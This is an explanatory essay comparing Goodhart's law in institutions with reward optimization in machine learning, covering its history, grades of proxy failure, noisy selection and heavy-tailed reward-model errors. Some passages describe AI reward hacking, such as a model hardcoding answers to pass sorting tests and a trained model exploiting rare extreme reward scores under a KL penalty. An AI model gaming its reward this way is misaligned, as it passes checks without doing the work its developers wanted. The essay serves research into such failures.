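# Goodhart's law in institutions and machine learning: one mechanism or several?

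## What Goodhart's law says and why it is applied to AI

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote the first version in 1975 as a remark about monetary policy. Writers have since applied it to school examinations, hospital targets, police statistics and academic rankings, and AI researchers now apply it to the training of their systems. A school whose funding depends on test results may drill pupils for the test at the expense of everything else, and a computer program trained to earn a high score may find a way to earn it without doing the task. These failures look alike, but it is less clear whether they have the same cause. Institutions have left decades of records on targets that failed, and those records can help AI developers only if the causes have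 something in common.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart was working at the Bank of England when he presented "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume the following year, lists the paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The law comes from his statement that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A statistical regularity is a relation in past data that lets people roughly estimate one number from another. Goodhart was writing about the relation between the quantity of money and national income, which central banks had begun to rely on to fight inflation.

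In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he described the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only "limited empirical observation" behind it, and wrote that he had never expected people to use it seriously. The entry also shows that he was concerned with the conduct of authorities as well as cheating by the people they control. Authorities that have announced a target want to claim success, and may ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it.

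The American social psychologist Donald Campbell had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion about social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) he stated what is now called Campbell's law: the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first claim is about the indicator and the second is about the activity it measures. Campbell illustrated both with police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some departments made the statistic unreliable by leaving complaints off the books until they had solved them. The measure also distorted sentencing, because some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, probably including ones they had not committed. Campbell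 took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

Campbell probably came first, though this is disputed. He presented a version of his paper at Visegrád in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. Jeffery Rodamar, writing in the magazine *Significance* in 2018, concluded that Campbell had priority and traced earlier forms of the idea to about 1969. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, the AI-safety researchers Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) cite Rodamar and say that Campbell "arguably" came first. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, agrees that Campbell was first but adds that the two men were studying different things. Campbell was concerned with the behaviour of participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was concerned with inference from a relation in the data that breaks down when the rules change, which economists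 know better as the Lucas critique. An AI system in training might run into Goodhart's problem even if little in it resembles Campbell's participants.

Keith Hoskin, in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, turned Goodhart's remark into a general rule about measures and targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then gave the rule its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her immediate subject was examination performance, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers. Strathern's sentence leaves out the statistics, the purpose of control and Goodhart's cautious "tend to", which makes it easier to remember but much harder to test. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart was making a technical point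 and, given the job he held, can hardly have been arguing against targets in general.

### Goal, proxy, regulator, agent

Suppose an education ministry wants children to read well. It cannot observe this directly, so it sets an annual reading test and pays each school according to its average mark. Good reading is the goal, which is what the person or institution setting the measure wants. The mark is the proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The ministry is the regulator, because it hands out rewards based on the proxy, and the schools are the agents, because their rewards depend on it.

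Optimization pressure is how hard the regulator or the agents push on the proxy. It is slight if the ministry merely publishes the marks, greater if a tenth of a school's budget depends on them, and greater still if head teachers can lose their jobs over them. If the marks climb for five years while the children read no better than before, optimizing the proxy has worsened its relation to the goal, which is a Goodhart effect. If a school brought this about on purpose, say by rehearsing leaked questions, it was gaming the test. A Goodhart effect can also occur without gaming. A ministry that picks out the best school in the country on one year's marks will probably pick one that also had a lucky year, even if every teacher is honest.

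### How an AI system learns from a reward

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a program with many adjustable values, often billions. It produces an answer to a prompt, and because chance plays a part, it may answer the same prompt differently the next time. In reinforcement learning, the developer adds a procedure that scores each answer with a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's values slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The method is attractive because the developer never has to spell out how to earn the reward, but for the same reason the developer may not know how the model is earning it.

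Scoring answers is the hard part of training, because developers want answers that are true and useful and cannot measure those qualities directly. They therefore train models on a proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes proxies built from human judgments, labels from another AI system, or automatic checks such as software tests.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. A person compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and fits the reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two answers predicts the choice. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance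 that a person prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points means 88 percent. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, and its score can serve as the training target.

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. One way is best-of-n sampling, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) examines alongside reinforcement learning. The language model generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. When n is 1, there is nothing to select between, so there is no pressure on the proxy. When n is 1,000, the highest-scoring answer may be the best one, or it may have scored highest because of a flaw in the scoring.

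Researchers need some way to express how hard they have pushed, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained model's outputs have moved from those of its starting point. For each possible output, divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that the new model produces:

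KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(y) · log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to a certain question equally often, and training shifts it to "yes" 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then about 0.37. Measured in the other direction, from new to old, it is about 0.51. Because the value depends on the direction, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common phrase "KL distance" as imprecise. For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives roughly 0.6 for four draws and 5.9 for a thousand.

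Developers also use KL divergence to limit optimization, often by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward so that the model is penalized for drifting from its starting point. They do this to guard against overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy past the point where the goal stops improving and starts to get worse. Lambert writes that an overoptimized language model can produce nonsensical text. KL divergence is a rough measure of optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that best-of-n both improved answers and degraded them more than reinforcement learning did for the same KL divergence, so the same value can reflect different amounts of pressure when the methods differ.

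The terms used for the reading test also fit this case. The goal is what the developers want, the proxy is the reward, the regulator is the training process, and the agent is the model. The training process and the model don't need intentions for these terms to apply.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on its training or test signal without doing what its developers wanted. Suppose a developer trains a model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and rewards it when the program correctly sorts five particular lists. The model writes a program that recognises those five lists and prints a stored answer for each. This earns the full reward, but the program cannot sort any other list.

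### Four types of Goodhart effect

The sorting program and the leaked questions may seem similar. The school with the lucky year was also a Goodhart case, although nobody there exploited anything. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote their paper to distinguish such cases, and many later writers use their four types.

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the top scorers are usually not quite as good as their scores.
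- Extremal Goodhart: extreme values of the proxy lie where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as may be true of a pupil who has done nothing but practice papers for a year.
- Causal Goodhart: intervening on the proxy or its causes breaks the relation that made it informative, as when a ministry orders lessons in exam technique that raise marks and teach nobody to read.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with other aims exploits the proxy, as when a school sends its weakest readers on a trip on the day of the test.

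Manheim and Garrabrant note that the types often occur together. Only the adversarial type requires an agent whose aims differ from the regulator's. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal types.

### The argument from institutions to AI

Their paper also says AI researchers in particular should care about Goodhart effects, because how much these effects matter depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and AI adds a great deal of that power. Goodhart himself has since applied the law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a statistician who fits a prediction formula to past data that nobody had manipulated and then publishes it, after which people change the facts about themselves that the formula weighs most heavily. In that study people game the algorithm, whereas in reward hacking the AI system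 itself does the gaming.

Recent technical papers tend to treat the connection as settled. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes the exploitation of reward functions as "a failure mode unified under Goodhart's Law" and finds that the same law applies wherever people write down rules. It also reports that reinforcement learning in regulated settings can lead a language model to exploit gaps in real regulations without being instructed to. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the research on reward hacking as showing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. If so, it should make little difference whether the agent is a head teacher or a piece of software.

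Yet the 2026 paper on regulations cites Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, among other works, for this unity. Garrabrant writes in MIRI's *New paper*, his announcement of the paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, that Goodhart's law "is not a single phenomenon". Both descriptions could be right if the four types occur in both institutions and machine learning, but they could conflict if schools mostly suffer from one type and language models from another.

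A mechanism, in this dispute, is the chain of causes by which optimizing a proxy spoils its relation to the goal. Writers who use the history of school tests or hospital targets to warn about AI are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument of three steps:

1. The gaming of metrics in institutions and reward hacking in AI systems share a mechanism.
2. Where two cases share a mechanism, what people have learned about one supports conclusions about the other.
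3. So evidence from institutions bears on AI.

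## What counts as a Goodhart effect: weaker correlation, lost gains or harm

Whether Goodhart's law involves the same mechanism in schools and AI systems depends on what counts as a Goodhart effect. Suppose an education ministry raises the stakes of its reading test and the average mark goes up by ten points. A critic who cites Goodhart's law might mean that marks are now a poorer guide to who reads well, or that reading has improved by only three points. The critic might also mean that reading improved for a while and then slipped back, or that children read worse than they did before the stakes went up. Writers use the same name for all four, although the ministry would have good reason to keep the test in some cases and scrap it in others.

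### Four grades of failure

The complaints can be put more exactly:

- (a) Weaker correlation: among cases that score above some threshold, proxy and goal correlate less closely than they do in the whole population, and the correlation shrinks as the threshold rises.
- (b) Lost gains: the goal rises with optimization pressure, but by less than the proxy suggests. In the limiting case the goal levels off while the proxy keeps climbing.
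- (c) Reversal: the goal rises up to some level of pressure and falls beyond it. This is the pattern that AI researchers call overoptimization.
- (d) Net harm: the goal ends below the value it had under no pressure at all.

A reversal does not always end in net harm. If children's reading ability rises by eight points and then falls by three, they are still five points ahead. Net harm can also occur without a reversal, if the outcome being targeted gets worse from the start.

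Weaker correlation and lost gains can both appear while the goal keeps rising. Suppose the ministry also uses its test to pick pupils for a scholarship. Reading ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, luck on the day adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, and both are normally distributed. The correlation between mark and ability is 0.89 across all pupils, 0.77 among the top half by mark, and 0.53 among the top 1%. Yet the top half read 7 points better than the average pupil, and the top 1% read 24 points better. The test is as accurate as before, but the correlation drops because the selected pupils have similar marks, so luck accounts for more of the differences that remain.

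The top 1% score about 30 points above average, so their ability is on average 6 points below their marks. A ministry that treats marks as an exact measure of ability will expect too much of these pupils. If it knows the size of the error, it can take a fifth off each pupil's lead over the average, and its forecasts will then be right on average. Old data are enough to correct for lost gains of this sort. A shortfall is more worrying if ability is below even the corrected forecast, as it would be if schools had begun to drill pupils for the test.

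Some researchers use Goodhart's name only for reversals. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use "Goodharting" for cases where optimizing the proxy first improves the true objective but makes it worse past some threshold. They treat Goodharting as one instance of reward gaming, another name for reward hacking. To measure the effect, they scale the true objective from 0, the worst that any behaviour could achieve, to 1, the best, and subtract its value at full optimization pressure from its highest value at any level of pressure. A system that starts at 0.3, peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 has dropped by 0.2, although it ends well above its starting point. This narrow definition is useful because a developer who can locate the peak can stop optimizing there.

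### Weak, strong and benign versions

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ. They keep only the top fraction of cases by proxy and examine how the correlation between M and G changes as that fraction shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation approaches zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful. They add an "infinite" version, in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Which version occurs depends largely on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values.

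Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also consider the expected value of the goal. In their benign version, the correlation goes to zero but the expected value still rises to its maximum, as in the scholarship example. In their weak version, the expected value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in their strong version it falls to its minimum.

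The 2024 and 2025 papers, which share an author, therefore define "strong" differently. One of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples has a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discrepancy that is occasionally enormous. As selection tightens, the average goal rises, then drops sharply and returns to one half, its value without selection. This case is strong by the 2024 definition because the correlation turns negative along the way, but only weak by the 2025 definition because the average never falls to 0.

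| As selection tightens | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation goes to zero, goal keeps rising | weak | benign | (a), usually with (b) |
| Correlation goes to zero, goal levels off | weak | weak | (a) and (b) |
| Goal rises, then falls back to its starting average | strong | weak | (c) |
| Goal sinks to its lowest possible value | strong, or infinite if it has no lower limit | strong | (d) |

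The 2025 definition of "weak" compares the goal with its best attainable value, while net harm compares it with the starting point, so a result can fall far short of the best value without being worse than the starting point. In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored them with a proxy that underestimated how addictive the user would find the content. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the best proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version available scored 56,539. Nearly all of the possible gain was lost, but we cannot tell from these two figures whether a version picked at random would have done better than 986.

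### Poor from the start, or made worse

A proxy can also fail for reasons unrelated to optimization. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that Goodhart-like failures in many fields are one phenomenon, which they call proxy failure. Several of the twenty commentaries published with the article offered examples that did not fit its original definition, so in their reply John and colleagues distinguish open from closed proxy failure. In open failure the proxy is poor for reasons external to the optimization, while in closed failure it gets worse because people or processes are optimizing it.

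John and colleagues think the distinction matters because the two kinds of failure can require opposite remedies. With open failure, relying more heavily on the proxy may bring the goal closer, whereas with closed failure it tends to make matters worse. Their main example is a commentary by the philosopher Konrad Szocik, who argues that counting women and non-white people in positions of power has not ended sexism or racism. John and colleagues answer that most of Szocik's evidence points to open failure. Quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for women elsewhere, they argue, but that is a reason to apply quotas more widely. They accept that quotas could also cause closed failure if they provoked a backlash or created an illusion of success that discouraged further effort.

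The advice to rely more on an openly failing proxy holds only if the proxy carries some information about the goal. Raising the stakes on a reading test that measured shoe size would not improve it. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure is open or closed. According to another commentary, psychologists routinely use test scores without enough evidence that the scores measure what they are supposed to. John and colleagues class this as open failure if the goal is to understand a psychological trait, because the trait is hard to measure. If the goal is to publish valid results, they class it as closed, because competition for journal space favours simple scores and squeezes out the checks on them.

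A Goodhart effect, defined as a worsening caused by optimization, corresponds to closed failure. Selection on a noisy measure does not fit neatly into either category. Picking scholars more strictly weakens the correlation among those picked, which resembles closed failure. But the test was noisy from the start, and stricter selection still finds better readers, so the remedy for open failure is the right one. Telling the two failures apart in practice requires knowing how good the proxy was before anyone optimized for it, which institutions seldom check.

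### Thermostats, inflated grades and famous theorems

In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel when the weather turns cold, and the room stays at 20 degrees. Someone who saw only the fuel use and room temperature would find no correlation and might conclude that heating does not warm houses. The economist Nick Rowe calls this "Milton Friedman's thermostat", and used it on the podcast Macro Musings to illustrate how a good central bank works. The blogger oddacious, in *A hand on the thermostat*, applies it to the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and inflation. The Bank of Canada tries to hold inflation at 2%, so a graph of inflation against anything else should look flat, and any remaining slope reflects the bank's mistakes. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, likewise argues that the relation between monetary conditions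 and inflation broke down in the United States because the Federal Reserve succeeded in stabilizing inflation.

Successful control can weaken an indicator's correlation with the outcome, just as it can for an instrument such as the fuel used to heat a room. The blog post *monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017) quotes economists who found that measured inflation expectations had stopped helping to forecast inflation. They thought this was probably a side effect of monetary policy's success in stabilizing expectations. This fits Goodhart's own sentence, because a statistical regularity collapsed once an authority used it for control, even though the authority got what it wanted. An observer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether control has failed, and has to check the outcome itself.

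Grade inflation can make marks misleading without weakening their correlation with learning. Suppose a university's marks all rise by ten points over a decade while its students learn no more than before. Adding a constant to every mark leaves correlations unchanged, so the marks still rank the students of any one year as well as they did before. An employer can rely on them to choose between two graduates of the same year, but a minister who compares this year's average with the average from ten years ago will wrongly conclude that students are learning more. Ranking suffers only when so many students reach the top mark that it no longer separates them. A proxy can therefore mislead without a weaker correlation, and the thermostat shows that a weaker correlation does not prove that control has failed.

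A harder case comes from mathematics. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The signatories object to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then study and simplify until students could learn it from a textbook. Now, the signatories write, solutions often arrive in a rush, with no time to write them up properly or isolate the new ideas.

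The declaration makes several complaints. The correlation has weakened if a solution no longer reliably signals insight, and gains are lost if solutions multiply faster than anyone can absorb them. The signatories also warn that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground", which would be net harm. They do not measure this danger, and doing so would be difficult because nobody has a scale for mathematical understanding.

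Mathematicians also disagree about which is the proxy and which is the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but places mathematicians on a spectrum. Some want understanding and value problems as a way to get it, while others want above all to solve problems and value understanding as the means. For the second group, a solved problem is the goal, so no Goodhart effect has occurred. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. John and colleagues met similar disputes about their own examples, and replied that proxy failure always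 depends on what one names as the regulator, goal and agent.

### How much the claim says about schools and AI

The claim that Goodhart's law holds in both institutions and machine learning is nearly trivial if it means only that the correlation between proxy and goal weakens. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when the goal and the discrepancy between proxy and goal are both normally distributed, selecting ever more strictly on the proxy drives the correlation to zero, however goal and discrepancy are related. Selecting apples with an unreliable scale would have a similar effect. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation approaches 1 if extreme values are sufficiently more common in the goal than in the discrepancy. Still, weaker correlation is so widespread that finding it in both schools and language models is evidence of little beyond imperfect measurement in both. Lost gains are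 almost as weak as evidence, unless they exceed what the known error in the measure would predict.

A claim about reversals could easily be false. Even in simulated environments, where researchers can compute the true objective exactly, Karwowski and colleagues found that it dropped in only 19.3% of their experiments. To find a reversal in schools, researchers would have to compare several levels of pressure, for example by making none, a tenth and half of the budget depend on the test, and measure reading at each level with a second test that carried no reward. To show net harm, they would also need to measure reading before the stakes went up, or in comparable schools where the stakes never did.

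Many familiar stories about institutions lack evidence of net harm. Proof that teachers leaked the questions shows that the marks were false, but not that the children read worse than before. In John and colleagues' account of the rat bounty in colonial Hanoi, the proxy did cause net harm. The French authorities paid residents for rat tails, some residents bred rats to collect the money, and when the programme ended they released the animals and the rat population surged. But John and colleagues do not require net harm for proxy failure. They count any divergence of the proxy from the goal, which makes it much easier to find the same phenomenon in markets, brains and peacocks' tails, but leaves open whether pressure does comparable damage in each.

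## Selection on a noisy measure: failure without anyone gaming

Regressional Goodhart can occur even when nobody reacts to the measure. For example, scholarship winners may read less well than their marks suggest because some had a lucky day. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart the simplest and most fundamental of their four types. They write that it "cannot be avoided", since every inexact measure is subject to it. That makes it the easiest mechanism to find in both institutions and AI, but whether it does harm depends on the kind of errors in the measure.

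### Why top scorers fall short of their scores

Write the proxy as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is the error. Suppose that G and X are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, so that the measure is neither too generous nor too harsh overall. Let b be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the goal:

b = var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

Now take the quantity G − bM. Its covariance with M is var(G) − b · (var(G) + var(X)), which is zero because of how b is defined. G and M are jointly normal, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. Learning that a case scored m therefore tells us nothing about G − bM, whose average stays at zero. So the average of G must be bm:

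E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(X))

If the goal and the noise each have variance 1, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is luck. The best of 100 candidates will on average score about 3.5 and have a goal value of about 1.8. The best of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and have a goal value of about 2.7. The gap between score and goal grows from 1.8 to 2.7, but the goal value rises by the same amount. A perfect measure would have found a candidate with a goal value of about 2.5 in the smaller group and 3.9 in the larger, so noise does make the selection worse. Still, choosing the top scorer is the right decision in both groups.

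However strict the selection, each extra point of score corresponds to an average of half a point more of the goal. One could therefore reasonably deny that this is a Goodhart effect, even though the correlation between score and goal weakens among the selected candidates.

### Budgets, grants, careers and chatbot answers

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. They simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The figures below come from their 2007 correction, because a programming error made the disappointment look much smaller in the original paper.

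| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest in the first row, where the options are equally good and choosing one over another does no harm. Disappointment is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the selection has done.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which starts from what such options are usually worth and moves towards the estimate only as far as its precision justifies. In the normal case this means multiplying by b. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the adjustment changes the forecast but not the ranking. If some are noisier than others, it can also change the decision. Suppose a company's projects have true values that average 0 with a variance of 1. A rough estimate puts project A at 3, with an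 error variance of 3, and a careful one puts project B at 2, with an error variance of 0.25. After adjustment A is worth 0.75 and B is worth 1.6, so the company should choose B.

The same formula applies to a research council that funds the top tenth of its applications. If merit and panel error have equal variances, the funded projects will average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean application in merit, compared with 1.75 if the panel made no errors. Averaging in the scores of a second, independent panel halves the error variance and raises the figure from 1.24 to 1.43.

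Noise matters more after several rounds of selection, because the people who remain are more alike in skill. If promotions have cut the variance in skill to a quarter, and the next assessment is as noisy as the first, b drops from one half to one fifth. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) uses this reasoning to explain March and March's 1977 finding that the chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary from one Wisconsin school superintendent to another. The finding fits a pool of people with nearly equal skill, but it would also fit promotions that had never tracked skill.

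In best-of-n sampling, the candidates are answers from a language model and the score comes from a reward model. If quality and error are both normal with variance 1, the best of 100 answers has an expected quality of 1.8 and the best of 10,000 has 2.7, as before. The KL divergence rises from 3.6 to 8.2 by the usual formula. Generating a hundred times as many answers raises expected quality by less than one standard deviation, but expected quality never falls as the number of answers grows. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw answers get worse under strong selection, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for the reward models they used.

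### When the errors have heavy tails

The obvious assumption to question is that the error is normal. Normal errors are almost never far from the average. About one in 44 is more than two standard deviations above it, and about one in a billion is more than six above. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does with financial returns. This means that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t.

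In the table below, the goal is still normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 3. One column uses normal error, and the other uses error from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails.

| Score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

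At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed measure is the better guide because most of its errors are small. At 10 and 20, it is nearly useless. With normal errors, a score of 20 most likely comes from both an unusually high goal and an unusually high error. With heavy-tailed errors, it is far more likely to come from a very large error alone, and such errors are as common in mediocre cases as in good ones. As the score rises further with heavy tails, the expected goal falls back to zero, the population average.

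The same thing happens in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation turns negative on the way because the error follows a power law, meaning that its probability density falls off as a power of its size. With such an error, the more error a case needs to pass a threshold, the further past the threshold it tends to land. Suppose the density falls as x^−3.5 and the threshold is 10. A case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large average 16.7, so its expected score if it passes is 16.7. A case with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and errors that large average 15, so its expected score if it passes is 16, lower than that of the worse case.

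El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that with exponential errors, which lie on the boundary between light and heavy tails, this goal rises and then stays level. For power-law errors, they offer a rule of thumb for how selective a regulator should be. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, the regulator should not be more selective than the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any measure of people reaches. The rule does not apply to normal errors, where stricter selection keeps improving the goal, so a regulator can't tell from a correlation of 0.9 across ordinary cases whether it is safe to pick the top 1%.

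### Why a KL penalty may not help

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the KL penalty developers use against overoptimization can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The proof constructs a model that behaves as it did before training, except that it occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score.

Suppose that before training, one answer in a billion scores above 1,000, and that the trained model gives such an answer once in a hundred times. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, less than if a model went from saying "yes" half the time to 90% of the time. If the tail shrinks with the cube of the score, one answer in 10^18 scores above a million. A model that gives one of those every 100,000 answers also gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The average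 reward can therefore be made arbitrarily high with an arbitrarily small penalty, while nearly every answer is the same as before and the answers meet the goal hardly any better. This doesn't work when the error is normally distributed, because high scores are then so rare that making them common enough for the same gain takes more KL divergence the higher the scores are.

Kwa and colleagues showed that such models exist, but training may not find them. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which leaves room for the goal to improve. They are more pessimistic about holding the KL divergence fixed, because a model can then gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers. They also proved a similar result for keeping only answers that score above a threshold, a method closely related to best-of-n,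 so the problem is not limited to KL divergence.

One remedy is to cap the reward, but this can create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that would no longer act to avoid huge losses. The online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests limiting the factor by which training may raise the odds of any action. In the example above, a limit of 100 would keep the share of answers scoring above 1,000 to at most one in ten million.

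Developers need the proxy's error to be independent of the goal as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that under both conditions, loosening the KL penalty raises the goal without limit, provided the goal has no upper bound. Without independence, this is not guaranteed. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy measures very good and very bad answers exactly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Extremely high scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers, since only those can be overrated, and no amount of selection will push expected quality past the top of the mediocre range. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, so a developer who checked for bias would find none.

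When the error depends on the goal, a lighter-tailed error can be worse, contrary to the usual advice. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which large errors go mostly to answers with a low goal value. Selection then drives the goal value to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

### Whether the most successful are the most able

If luck in human careers has heavy tails, the people at the very top should be less able than those just below them. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in *PNAS* in 2012 that this can happen. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes their two models. In the first, simulated agents with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one likelier. Without this feedback, the number of successes rises linearly with skill. When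 the feedback is strong, the agents with the most successes are on average less skilled than those with somewhat fewer. Very skilled agents are rare and have little to gain from luck, whereas moderately skilled agents are common, and a few of them have early successes that lead to many more. The second model replaces the feedback with random noise and gives similar results when the noise is strong.

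*A normative theory of luck* reports a later analysis by Liu of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. This is fairly direct evidence of a reversal, since the next single serves as a second test. But it tests popularity, which a record company looking for hits would care about more than musical talent.

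Evidence from wages is more contested. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military conscripts (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2023). Ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relation gets steeper near the top, both for earnings by ability and for ability by earnings. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) studied Finland and Norway.

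Even if the Swedish plateau is real, it doesn't establish that luck decides who earns the most. The best-paid men may differ from the merely well-paid in traits such as motivation and social skills, which employers also pay for but the conscription test was not designed to measure.

### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 short texts from a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the result was ambiguous for the larger model's scores on random text. Since random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed for attacking chatbots. Using the best text they found for 1% of answers would add less than 0.03 to the average reward, despite a KL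 divergence of about 13.

Kwa and colleagues inferred from these tests of the scores that the errors are probably light-tailed too. This is reasonable, but it rests on only two fairly small models, and a stronger search might have found more extreme scores. In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi were still calling for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

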